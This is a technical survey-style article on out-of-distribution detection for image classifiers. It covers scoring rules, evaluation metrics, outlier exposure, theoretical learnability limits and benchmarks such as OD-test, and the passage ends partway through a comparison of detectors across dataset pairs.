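# Out-of-distribution detectors and unseen outliers: why they fail to transfer, and what proportion estimation and model selection offer

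## What an out-of-distribution detector is, and why choosing one is hard

An image classifier learns a fixed list of categories from its training images and assigns one of them to every image it receives, even when the image fits none of them. Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. An input from the same distribution as the training data is in-distribution (ID), and an input from any other distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier. The classifier's confidence is an unreliable way to tell them apart. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They worried that a medical model could confidently diagnose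 a case it should pass to a doctor.

Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition address much the same problem as out-of-distribution detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the overlap between these fields, which differ mostly in what the training data contain and how researchers run the tests. Image benchmarks usually define outliers by category, so a car is an outlier for a classifier of animals. A blurry dog still counts as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognise dogs, according to *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares nearly 40 detection methods.

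### From a photograph to a decision

A detector has three parts: a trained network, a scoring rule that turns the network's response to an input into one number, and a threshold. The detector labels inputs that score above the threshold as in-distribution (ID) and the rest as out-of-distribution (OOD).

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares two scores on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The network computes a raw number, the logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the ten logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Given a photograph of a house number from SVHN, a collection of street-view digits, the network assigned one class a probability of 0.99, even though no class fits a house number. A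 CIFAR-10 picture got 1.0, which leaves almost no room for a threshold between the two. The negative energy, a different score computed from the same logits, was 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture, so a threshold of 9, for example, would reject the first and keep the second.

That is one pair of images, chosen to illustrate the point. Over the whole SVHN test set, with the threshold set so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images passed, 36% of the house numbers still passed with the energy score, compared with 48% with the softmax probability.

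### Five scoring rules

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability, scores an input by the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class. It has no settings to adjust. It can work as a detector even when it is badly wrong as a probability, as long as it tends to be higher for ID inputs than for outliers.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which changes the baseline in two ways. It divides the logits by a constant, the temperature T, before the softmax, and it shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the predicted class's probability. The shift tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of outliers, which widens the gap between them.

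Liu and colleagues' energy score (strictly, the negative of the energy) is log Σ exp(fᵢ), where fᵢ is the logit of class i and the temperature is 1. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus this quantity, so the softmax discards how large the logits were. In the example above, the top logit is about 7.1 for the house number and 11.2 for the CIFAR-10 picture, but converting the logits to probabilities removes that difference.

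The Mahalanobis score is computed from the network's features, the vector of internal activations just before the output layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, using one covariance matrix for all classes. They score an input by its distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by that covariance. Their full version adds a pixel shift like ODIN's and combines scores from several layers.

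Class features need not be Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on their network's features, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption. Their detector rescales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from the input to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training images, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. It treats an input as more normal when this distance is shorter.

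### How researchers measure a detector

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts as ID. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of outliers that it wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold lowers both, so an FPR means little without its TPR. Researchers usually report the FPR at a TPR of 95%, where a lower FPR is better.

AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random ID input as more normal than a random outlier, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network was 91% confident in its predictions on noise, but it still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%.

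The two measures can rank detectors differently. On photographs of textures, Liu and colleagues' energy score had a better (lower) FPR than the softmax baseline, 52.8% against 59.3%, but a worse (lower) AUROC, 85.2% against 88.5%. Which detector is better depends on whether the user cares about one operating point or the whole range.

Some papers reverse the convention. Zhang and colleagues and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) both treat outliers as the positive class. In the 2018 paper, the false positive rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches a given share of the outliers. An FPR of 20% at 95% TPR then means that the detector flags a fifth of ID inputs, whereas it usually means that the detector misses a fifth of outliers. The reversed threshold also depends on the outliers' scores, so nobody can set it from ID data alone. AUROC is the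 same under both conventions, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves every comparison between an ID input and an outlier unchanged. From here on, ID is the positive class.

### Setting the threshold from normal data

When ID is the positive class, the builder can set the threshold without any outliers. They run the detector on ID validation inputs held out from training and sort the scores. To get a TPR of 95% with 1,000 validation images, they set the threshold at the 50th lowest score, so that 950 images score above it. New ID inputs will pass at about the same rate.

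The same sorted list gives each new input a p-value, the share of ID validation inputs that score at least as abnormal as it does. If 12 of the 1,000 validation images score no higher than the new image, its p-value is 0.012. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 0.05 is equivalent to applying the 95% threshold. Xue, He and colleagues use p-values in *Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection via Sample-Aware Model Selection* because raw scores from different networks have different ranges, so they are not comparable. For ID inputs, the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the network, so a p-value of 0.03 is equally rare for normal inputs under every detector.

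A p-value measures how unusual the score would be if the input were ID, not the probability that the input is ID. An outlier that the network handles like a normal image can easily have a p-value of 0.6.

### The selection problem

Xue and colleagues write detection as a hypothesis test. Let P be the distribution of ID inputs and x the new input:

H₀: x comes from P  
H₁: x comes from some other distribution Q

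The builder knows the null hypothesis H₀ through plenty of ID samples, but the alternative H₁ is only "anything else". With score S and threshold λ, the TPR is the probability that S(x) > λ when x comes from P, and the builder can estimate it well from validation data before deployment. The FPR is the same probability when x comes from Q, and the builder can't estimate it from ID data, however much there is. The builder therefore controls the rate of false alarms but doesn't know the power of the test.

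Suppose the builder has several candidate detectors and sets each threshold for a TPR of 95%. The detectors then differ only in FPR, which the builder can't measure in this framework, and their ranking by FPR can change with Q. Sun and colleagues compared scoring rules on the same network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and found the following FPRs (in per cent, at 95% TPR).

| Test outliers | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
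|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54.4 | 9.2 | 28.0 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 10.2 | 67.7 | 18.5 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 27.5 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Textures | 55.2 | 23.2 | 26.7 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 42.8 | 83.5 | 47.8 |
| Average | 38.0 | 37.9 | 29.2 |

The energy and Mahalanobis detectors tie on average, but their results on SVHN and LSUN are nearly opposite. The nearest-neighbour rule has the best average of the three but is not the best on any single set. The subject of the pictures is also a poor guide to how a detector will perform. Three of the sets show scenes, yet the Mahalanobis detector accepts 6% of one and 83.5% of another.

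If every outlier in deployment resembles either SVHN or LSUN, a detector's overall FPR is the weighted average of its two rates in the table, because the threshold depends only on ID data. The Mahalanobis detector is then the better choice only if SVHN-like inputs make up more than about 56% of the outliers. The builder would need to know that percentage to choose between the detectors, and the training data contain no information about it.

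A detector's performance depends on the network as well as the rule. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the energy detector accepted 36% of SVHN images as in-distribution on Liu and colleagues' Wide ResNet and 54% on Sun and colleagues' ResNet-18. This is one reason some methods pool a library of differently trained networks instead of picking a single detector.

### Where outliers enter the process

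Builders usually have some outliers available, which they can use to train the network, tune a detector's settings, or choose among finished detectors. In outlier exposure, the network trains on auxiliary outliers alongside the normal data.

Tuning on outliers is easier to overlook, because a detector's threshold can be set without outliers even when its other settings were chosen using them. For ODIN, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that ε was tuned separately for each outlier dataset. A deployed detector can't be tuned this way, because the outliers it will meet aren't known in advance.

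Later results suggest that the choice of tuning outliers can matter, although Liang and colleagues thought it unimportant. Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN and their own Mahalanobis detector first on outliers from the test dataset, then on adversarial images, which are ID images with tiny changes computed to make the classifier err. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, ODIN's FPR was 13.4% with the matching outliers and 59.7% with the adversarial ones, while the Mahalanobis detector's rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. This is a severe test, because adversarial images are very unlike the house numbers in SVHN. But in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the ordinary tuning sets of the OpenOOD benchmark and still found enough variation to change the ranking of detectors.

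Zhang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by reserving validation outliers for tuning whose categories never appear among the test outliers. For CIFAR-10, these are 1,000 images in 20 categories from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of objects. But the remaining Tiny ImageNet categories serve as test outliers, so the validation outliers still share a source with part of the test.

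That leaves the choice among finished detectors. *M3OOD* (2025), for example, uses a trained predictor to estimate how well each candidate would perform on a new dataset and selects the one with the highest estimate. A choice is unavoidable because Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best on every dataset.

### Near and far outliers

*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near outliers as images that differ from the ID data only in what they depict, and far outliers as images that also differ visibly in type. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 other classes. The far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

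Near outliers are usually harder to detect than far ones. Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random, trained a DenseNet on 80 classes and used the other 20 as outliers. ODIN accepted 81% of these outliers as in-distribution, compared with 23% of crops from Tiny ImageNet. The pattern also appears in text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to tag parts of speech in newspaper articles, and the softmax baseline's AUROC was 80% on tweets but 61% on blogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) argues that near outliers matter more in safety-critical use, and that the outlier sets commonly used to test CIFAR classifiers consist mainly of far ones.

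Even far outliers are hard for some detectors. House numbers and Places365 scenes are both far from CIFAR-10, but in Sun and colleagues' comparison the energy score missed more than half of the house numbers, and the Mahalanobis score missed more than four fifths of the Places365 scenes.

ImageNet's 1,000 categories leave little that is plainly unrelated, so Zhang and colleagues split its outlier sets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes the split that way. Under this split, near outliers are harder to detect almost by definition. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead bases the groups on measured distances between datasets and adds a middle group. SVHN falls in the middle group when CIFAR-10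 is the ID data but in the far group when Tiny ImageNet is, so the label depends on both the ID data and the outliers.

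## How training on one outlier set shapes a detector

Training a network on auxiliary outliers, the ones available before deployment, usually improves detection, sometimes by a lot. The effect depends on how those outliers relate to the test outliers that arrive later, and in some cases the training makes a detector worse.

### Outlier exposure

The standard method is outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. It adds one term to the classifier's usual loss. Let fₖ(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to class k, out of K classes. On an ID image with label y, the loss is −log f_y(x), which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. An auxiliary outlier has no correct class, so its target is the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of 1/K. Training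 minimises

E_ID[ −log f_y(x) ] + β · E_aux[ −(1/K) Σₖ log fₖ(x) ]

where the first average runs over ID images and the second over auxiliary outliers. With ten classes, the outlier term is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets 0.1. If the classifier instead gives one class 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each, the term rises to 4.15, so training pushes the classifier away from confident answers on outliers. The weight β was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The detector itself can stay the same as before: the builder still scores inputs by the maximum softmax probability, which should now be close to 1/K on anything resembling an auxiliary outlier.

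For their CIFAR experiments, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten passes over the ID data. The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of photographs from the web, excluding images that also appear in CIFAR. The test outliers came from other datasets and several kinds of synthetic noise.

They claimed that what the network learns from the auxiliary outliers carries over to kinds of outliers it wasn't trained on, and their averages support this. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the mean AUROC over the test sets rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. With CIFAR-100 it rose from 73.1% to 87.9%, and with Tiny ImageNet from 64.9% to 92.2%. For a text classifier that sorts questions by type, it rose from 82.1% to 99.3% after training with Wikipedia sentences as outliers.

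Some of the gains are on outliers that look nothing like the auxiliary set. A house-number classifier exposed only to natural photographs as outliers improved from 96.4% to 99.8% on icons and emojis. The CIFAR-10 classifier improved from 79.9% to 99.8% on noise images whose pixel values are all at one of two extremes.

But the gain nearly disappears on some near outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, tested on 69 other kinds, it rose from 61.5% to 63.1%.

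The choice of auxiliary set also mattered. When Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich made outliers by adding noise to the training images, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. When the researchers exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10 classes of CIFAR-100, the area under the precision-recall curve, another detection score in which higher is better, was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes, but only to 85.3% with 50. Cutting the 80 million web photographs to 50,000 made almost no difference.

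### What the trained score measures

Suppose we train a classifier to tell ID inputs, with density p, from an equal number of auxiliary outliers, with density q. The output p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) minimises the cross-entropy loss at a point x. The logit of this output, which serves as the detector's score, is log(p(x)/q(x)).

Outlier exposure trains a classifier with K classes instead of two, but the same ratio appears. Minimising its loss separately at each x gives

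fₖ(x) = w(x) · P(k | x) + (1 − w(x)) / K,  with w(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + β q(x))

where P(k | x) is the true probability of class k for an ID input. The ideal output is a blend of the correct answer and the uniform one, and the density ratio sets the proportions. If an image plainly belongs to one of ten classes but is equally common in the ID and auxiliary data, then with β = 0.5 the weight w is 2/3 and the classifier's confidence is 0.70.

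Neither formula includes the density of the test outliers. Where p and q are both close to zero, errors add almost nothing to the training loss, so the detector's output there depends on how the network extrapolates. A test outlier that resembles neither the ID data nor the auxiliary outliers falls in this region.

A one-dimensional example shows how badly this can go. Let ID inputs follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let auxiliary outliers follow N(4,1) and test outliers N(−4,1). The log ratio of the first two densities is

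(x − 4)²/2 − x²/2 = 8 − 4x

so the ideal trained score falls steadily as x increases. The obvious untrained score is the distance from zero, with shorter distances counting as more normal. The table gives both measures in per cent, with the FPR at a TPR of 95%.

| Score | AUROC, auxiliary kind | AUROC, test kind | FPR, auxiliary kind | FPR, test kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: 8 − 4x | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 100.0 |
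| Untrained: distance from zero | 99.5 | 99.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The trained score ranks an ID input and an outlier correctly whenever the outlier has the larger x. For auxiliary outliers, the outlier's x minus the ID input's x is normally distributed with mean 4 and variance 2, so the ranking is correct with probability Φ(4/√2), or 99.8%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For test outliers the mean is −4, and the probability drops to 0.2%. A typical ID input scores 8, while a typical test outlier scores 24, and a score of 24 corresponds to odds of 26 billion to one that the input is ID. Training cut the FPR on auxiliary outliers from 2.1% to 0.9% but raised it to 100% on test outliers.

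The score in this example separates N(0,1) from N(4,1) as well as any score can, so the failure does not come from faulty training. A builder who tested it on held-out auxiliary outliers would see an improvement. Real classifiers are less prone to this failure, because outlier exposure keeps the original classification task and its features. The example is also an extreme case, since it puts the two kinds of outlier on exactly opposite sides of the ID data.

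Still, something similar happens in the feature space of real networks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and kept only the 32 feature directions with the most variance across the pooled data from ImageNet and one outlier set. The Mahalanobis detector got better at catching that outlier set but significantly worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

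In the one-dimensional example, a broader auxiliary set solves the problem. If half the auxiliary outliers come from N(4,1) and half from N(−4,1), the ideal score becomes 8 − log cosh(4x). This score ranks inputs by their distance from zero, so AUROC is 99.5% for outliers on either side. If the auxiliary outliers are instead spread evenly over a very wide range, their density q is constant and the score depends only on p(x), the density of the ID data.

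Surrounding the ID data with training outliers is much harder when the inputs are images. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and no collection of photographs covers every direction in which an image could be unusual. Li and colleagues point out that even knowing the ID density p(x) exactly wouldn't be enough, because the best score for a given kind of outlier also depends on that outlier's density. In their example, the ID data follow N(0,1) and the outliers N(2,1). Scoring by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while scoring by x alone, with lower values more normal, gives 92.1%. The second score does better only because the outliers' mean is above the ID mean. If the outliers' mean were −2, its AUROC would be 7.9%.

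Density also fails in practice. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the probability density of images, on CIFAR-10, and it assigned higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 15.8%, far below chance. Fine-tuning with outlier exposure raised this to 75.8%, although the auxiliary set was the same general collection of web photographs. Auxiliary outliers can therefore provide rough information about which differences matter, which the ID data lack.

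### When training carries over

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared auxiliary sets at different distances from the ID data. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with no auxiliary outliers, with house numbers (SVHN), with CIFAR-10, or with artificial near outliers. The artificial outliers came from a generative network trained to produce images that looked like CIFAR-100 pictures but on which an ensemble of six classifiers disagreed. These images tend to contain patches of familiar objects arranged so oddly that no object is recognisable.

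The table shows the AUROC of their ResNet-50, in per cent. Dashes mark cases where the auxiliary and test outliers would have been the same kind.

| Auxiliary outliers | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Artificial near | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 79.0 | 56.4 | 79.5 |
| SVHN | – | 80.0 | 60.5 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0 | – | 62.6 | 83.1 |
| Artificial near | 87.0 | 81.7 | – | 84.4 |

Every auxiliary set helped on every unseen test set, so there was no reversal like the one in the one-dimensional example. But the size of the gain depended on the auxiliary set. On Tiny ImageNet, which no version of the network trained on, training with house numbers added half a point and training with the artificial near outliers added almost five. The near outliers even improved detection of house numbers, which are far outliers, more than CIFAR-10 did. A Wide ResNet gave the same ordering of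 auxiliary sets on Tiny ImageNet.

Mukhoti and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that real, varied photographs work better than generated outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found that a generative network raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while adding outlier exposure with web photographs brought it to 97.2%. However, Mukhoti and colleagues compared their artificial outliers with only two narrow datasets. They showed that near outliers work better than images of house numbers, but did not test them against a large, mixed collection such as the 80 million photographs.

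Li and colleagues found that a fairly broad auxiliary set didn't improve detection of every kind of outlier. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using TIN-597 from the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark as the auxiliary set. Detection improved on most of six outlier sets but not on MNIST, and they suggest this is because handwritten digits look so unlike natural images. That can't fully explain the result, since emojis and pixel noise are also unlike natural images, and detection of them did improve in the 2018 experiments. Whether detection of very distant outliers improves seems to depend on the network and the auxiliary set in ways that nobody can predict from the distance alone.

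In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also tested the classifier under covariate shift, where the image changes but the correct label doesn't. They used new images of its own ten classes, including photographs from two other datasets and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10 points, a loss that detection scores don't measure. This may be because, under the formula for fₖ(x), the ideal output is close to uniform where the ID density is low and the auxiliary set puts any weight. A foggy picture of a dog lies where the ID density is low, so if the auxiliary set puts any weight there, the classifier loses the information it needed to recognise the dog.

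Accuracy on ordinary ID images also fell in their experiment, which is less typical. In the 2018 work, fine-tuning with outliers raised the CIFAR-10 error rate only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and training with them from the start lowered it to 4.26%. The drop in accuracy under covariate shift matters most to users who want their model to handle changed conditions, such as images from a different hospital, and not just flag them.

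Adding an explicit class for outliers makes the dependence on the auxiliary set easier to see. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and gave it a third class, "outlier", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

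*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar failure with coloured digits. A classifier learned to separate normal digits from anomalies, but every anomaly in its training data was blue. The study then generated counterfactual explanations, which are altered versions of an image that the classifier would accept as normal. For a blue zero, these looked roughly like normal digits. For a cyan five or a yellow eight they did not, which suggests that the classifier had learned to detect blue. The study recommends outlier exposure with a varied set as less prone to this bias, which fits the experiments on variety above.

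### What any method can guarantee

The untrained score worked well in the one-dimensional example only because the outliers were far from the ID data. Learning theorists study which assumptions of this kind are needed to guarantee a detector's performance.

The usual setting treats a detection problem as a pair of distributions, one for ID inputs and one for outliers. The learner knows a set of possible pairs and receives samples from the ID distribution only. Its risk is

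(1 − ρ) · (share of ID inputs rejected) + ρ · (share of outliers accepted)

where ρ is the share of outliers among the test inputs. Detection is uniformly learnable if some fixed number of samples brings the risk close to the best achievable for every pair in the set. It is non-uniformly learnable if the number of samples may depend on the pair.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues proved the first main results on learnability. They showed that no detector can reach zero risk when the in-distribution data and the outliers overlap. They also showed that ruling out overlap isn't enough for uniform learnability, at least when the learner chooses from a family of rules with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of the family's flexibility. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and Liu derive a necessary condition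 for learnability and use it to prove several impossibility theorems, though they note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result by showing that detection is not learnable in general, even if the ID and OOD distributions never overlap and the learner can use any rule and as many samples as the particular problem needs. However many ID samples the learner has, infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions remain consistent with them, and outliers could lie in any gap between the samples. A learner that guards against all of these possibilities has to reject most normal inputs.

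They also prove that no method can guarantee an expected risk below ρ(1 − ρ) for all such pairs. If 10% of the inputs are outliers, that limit is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has a risk of 10%. In the worst case, then, even unlimited ID data would reduce the risk by at most one percentage point.

Garov and Chaudhuri assume that training includes no information about the test outliers, but their result still applies to outlier exposure with a fixed auxiliary set. The theorem covers every algorithm, including one that trains against a fixed set of 80 million photographs. The photographs help only if there is some reason to think the test outliers are related to them, and the auxiliary data can't confirm that extra assumption.

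Other assumptions do make detection learnable. If every outlier is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input, the learner can accept anything within τ of a training sample and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. The nearest-neighbour detector applies much the same idea in the network's feature space. If the ID data also lie within a region of known size, Garov and Chaudhuri can determine in advance how many samples are needed. They get similar guarantees without the gap τ if the two distributions don't overlap and either the ID density or the outlier density is smooth enough.

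The impossibility results concern the worst case, and detectors do much better than that on ordinary benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmark data may have some of the properties that make detection easier. Any guarantee a builder offers therefore depends on an assumption about the outliers.

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measure how much training on particular anomalies changes a detector, compared with training on normal data alone. Their measure, relative scoring bias, is the difference in the share of anomalies the two detectors catch at the same false-alarm rate. In the one-dimensional example, with 5% of ID inputs flagged, the trained score catches 1.1 percentage points more of the auxiliary outliers than the untrained score does, but 97.9 points less of the test outliers.

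Ye and colleagues compared several such pairs of detectors on images of clothing, satellite data and measurements of radio-spectrum misuse. The labelled anomalies helped with some types of test anomaly and hurt with others, and the size of the effect varied a great deal. This is a stronger warning than Mukhoti and colleagues' table, in which every auxiliary set helped at least a little.

They also calculate how many validation samples are enough to estimate the bias to within a chosen error. The number grows with the inverse square of that error. It also grows as anomalies become rarer, because one factor in the formula is 9 if half the samples are anomalies and 361 if a tenth are. But the estimate requires labelled anomalies representative of those the detector will face, and a builder who had them could train on them directly.

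### Broader and mixed outliers

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) tested whether a broad auxiliary set is enough to close the gap in detecting unseen outliers. They used four datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart: aircraft models, car models, butterfly species and bird species. For each dataset, they trained on some of the classes and held back the others as fine-grained outliers. Images from the other three datasets served as coarse outliers. The auxiliary set contained about 1.9 million web photographs, after they removed 491,000 images related to any of the four subjects.

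Their own method, MixOE, blends each auxiliary outlier with an ID image. If the ID image makes up a share m of the blend, the training target is

m · (correct label) + (1 − m) · (uniform distribution)

so the classifier's confidence should fall gradually as an image moves from ID to outlier. One version averages the pixels of the two images, and the other pastes a patch of one image onto the other. The share m varies at random, which produces some blends close to the ID data and others far from it.

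The table gives the false positive rates (in per cent) of the softmax baseline, plain outlier exposure and the patch version of MixOE at a 95% true positive rate. Each rate is an average over three random choices of held-out classes.

| ID data | Test outliers | Baseline | Outlier exposure | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Coarse | 28.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft | Fine-grained | 78.6 | 79.9 | 70.5 |
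| Cars | Coarse | 12.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cars | Fine-grained | 43.9 | 47.5 | 31.1 |
| Butterflies | Coarse | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Butterflies | Fine-grained | 67.2 | 69.0 | 59.8 |
| Birds | Coarse | 31.3 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| Birds | Fine-grained | 77.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 |

Plain outlier exposure removed most of the errors on coarse outliers, even though the auxiliary set contained nothing related to them. It made all four detectors slightly worse on fine-grained outliers, despite using an auxiliary set about as broad as a builder could hope to collect.

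To find out why, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues plotted the images in the network's feature space. The web photographs surrounded the region containing the coarse outliers. The fine-grained outliers spread over a much larger area, often close to or inside the clusters of ID images, and the web photographs left much of that area uncovered. This matches the density-ratio account, in which training controls the score where there are auxiliary outliers and the detector extrapolates elsewhere.

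MixOE trains on blends of ID images and outliers, and it lowered the FPR on fine-grained outliers in all four cases. It also raised classification accuracy by about one point on average. But the improvement is modest. The bird detector still accepts 73% of unknown species as known, and it accepts four times as many coarse outliers as plain outlier exposure does. Part of the benefit may not come from the outliers, because blending ID images only with each other also improved fine-grained detection, though by less.

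Moving auxiliary outliers closer to the ID data has a limit, because some of them may be normal. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied generated outliers that accidentally show an ID class, such as a recognisable horse when horses are in the training data. The detector's FPR rises with the share of such images in the auxiliary set. In the formula for w(x), these images raise q where p is high, so the classifier loses confidence on normal inputs.

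Their remedy allows for such mistakes by the generator. They divide its input space into two regions and treat images generated from one as artificial ID data and images from the other as artificial outliers. The network learns to separate these two sets while also learning features in which the artificial ID data match the real ID data, so the artificial outliers should also be distinct from the real ID data. Compared with an earlier method based on generated outliers, this lowered the average FPR by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by 21 on ImageNet.

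Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blended the network's outputs instead of the images. Their method averages the logits of an ID image and an outlier and trains the average towards the same mixed target as MixOE. With the mixing shares drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this alone gave an FPR of 12.8% on birds, against 3.5% for MixOE. They then added a consistency term, which penalises any difference between the averaged logits and the logits of the blended image. This reduced the FPR to 0.8%, but adding the same term to ordinary MixOE reduced it to 0.4%, so the consistency term seems to matter more than blending the logits. Adding the term to MixOE also lowered accuracy on birds from 84.9% to 79.6%.

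MixOE's FPR on unknown bird species was 73% in the original experiments but 3.5% here, although both papers describe the test outliers as held-out classes. A different convention for the metrics can't explain the gap, because a detector that accepts 73% of outliers at a TPR of 95% can have an AUROC of at most about 96%, and Shinohara and colleagues report 99.3% for MixOE. Their test must have been much easier for some other reason, so their results can't show whether logit blending or the consistency term would help with the unknown species that the original MixOE detector missed.

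## How much performance varies across unseen outliers

Measuring how well a detector transfers requires outliers that were not used to build it. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) designed OD-test for this purpose in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. The test uses three datasets. The first supplies the ID images, the second serves as the auxiliary outliers, and the third serves as the test outliers. The researchers fit a detector to separate the ID images from the auxiliary outliers, then test it on new ID images and the test outliers.

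Shafaei and colleagues used seven image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs 96 pixels wide, and added two kinds of random noise as outliers. They ran each method on all 308 compatible triplets. For comparison, they ran the usual two-dataset test, which fits and tests the detector on the same outlier dataset, on 46 pairs. Half the test images are outliers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

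A plain binary classifier, trained directly to tell the first dataset from the second, was almost perfect on pairs, but its average accuracy on triplets was 68%. If it still accepts nearly every ID image, it catches only about 36% of the new outliers. We would expect this kind of failure from the density-ratio argument, because training doesn't constrain the classifier's output on a third kind of image.

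Performance generally dropped more for methods with more freedom to fit the second dataset. A detector that thresholds the softmax probability fits only one number, so it can't learn much about particular outliers. OD-test sets even that number using the second dataset, but a builder can set it from ID data alone, so the test may overstate the drop for simple detectors.

Simple detectors still did poorly on realistic, high-dimensional photographs. ODIN was the most accurate method there, but all the methods averaged only 60% to 78%. Switching the ID data from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 also sharply lowered the accuracy of most methods, although the two datasets have the same image size and number of images. The variety of the ID data therefore seems to matter as well as image size.

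### No detector wins on every pair

An average over 308 triplets doesn't show whether the same detector wins each time. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared the softmax baseline, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets. They used a ResNet-34 throughout and no outliers for training or tuning. They then repeated the comparison with only a tenth of the ID training images. The table counts the pairs, out of 16, on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

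| Comparison | All ID training data | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis beats softmax | 14 | 7 |
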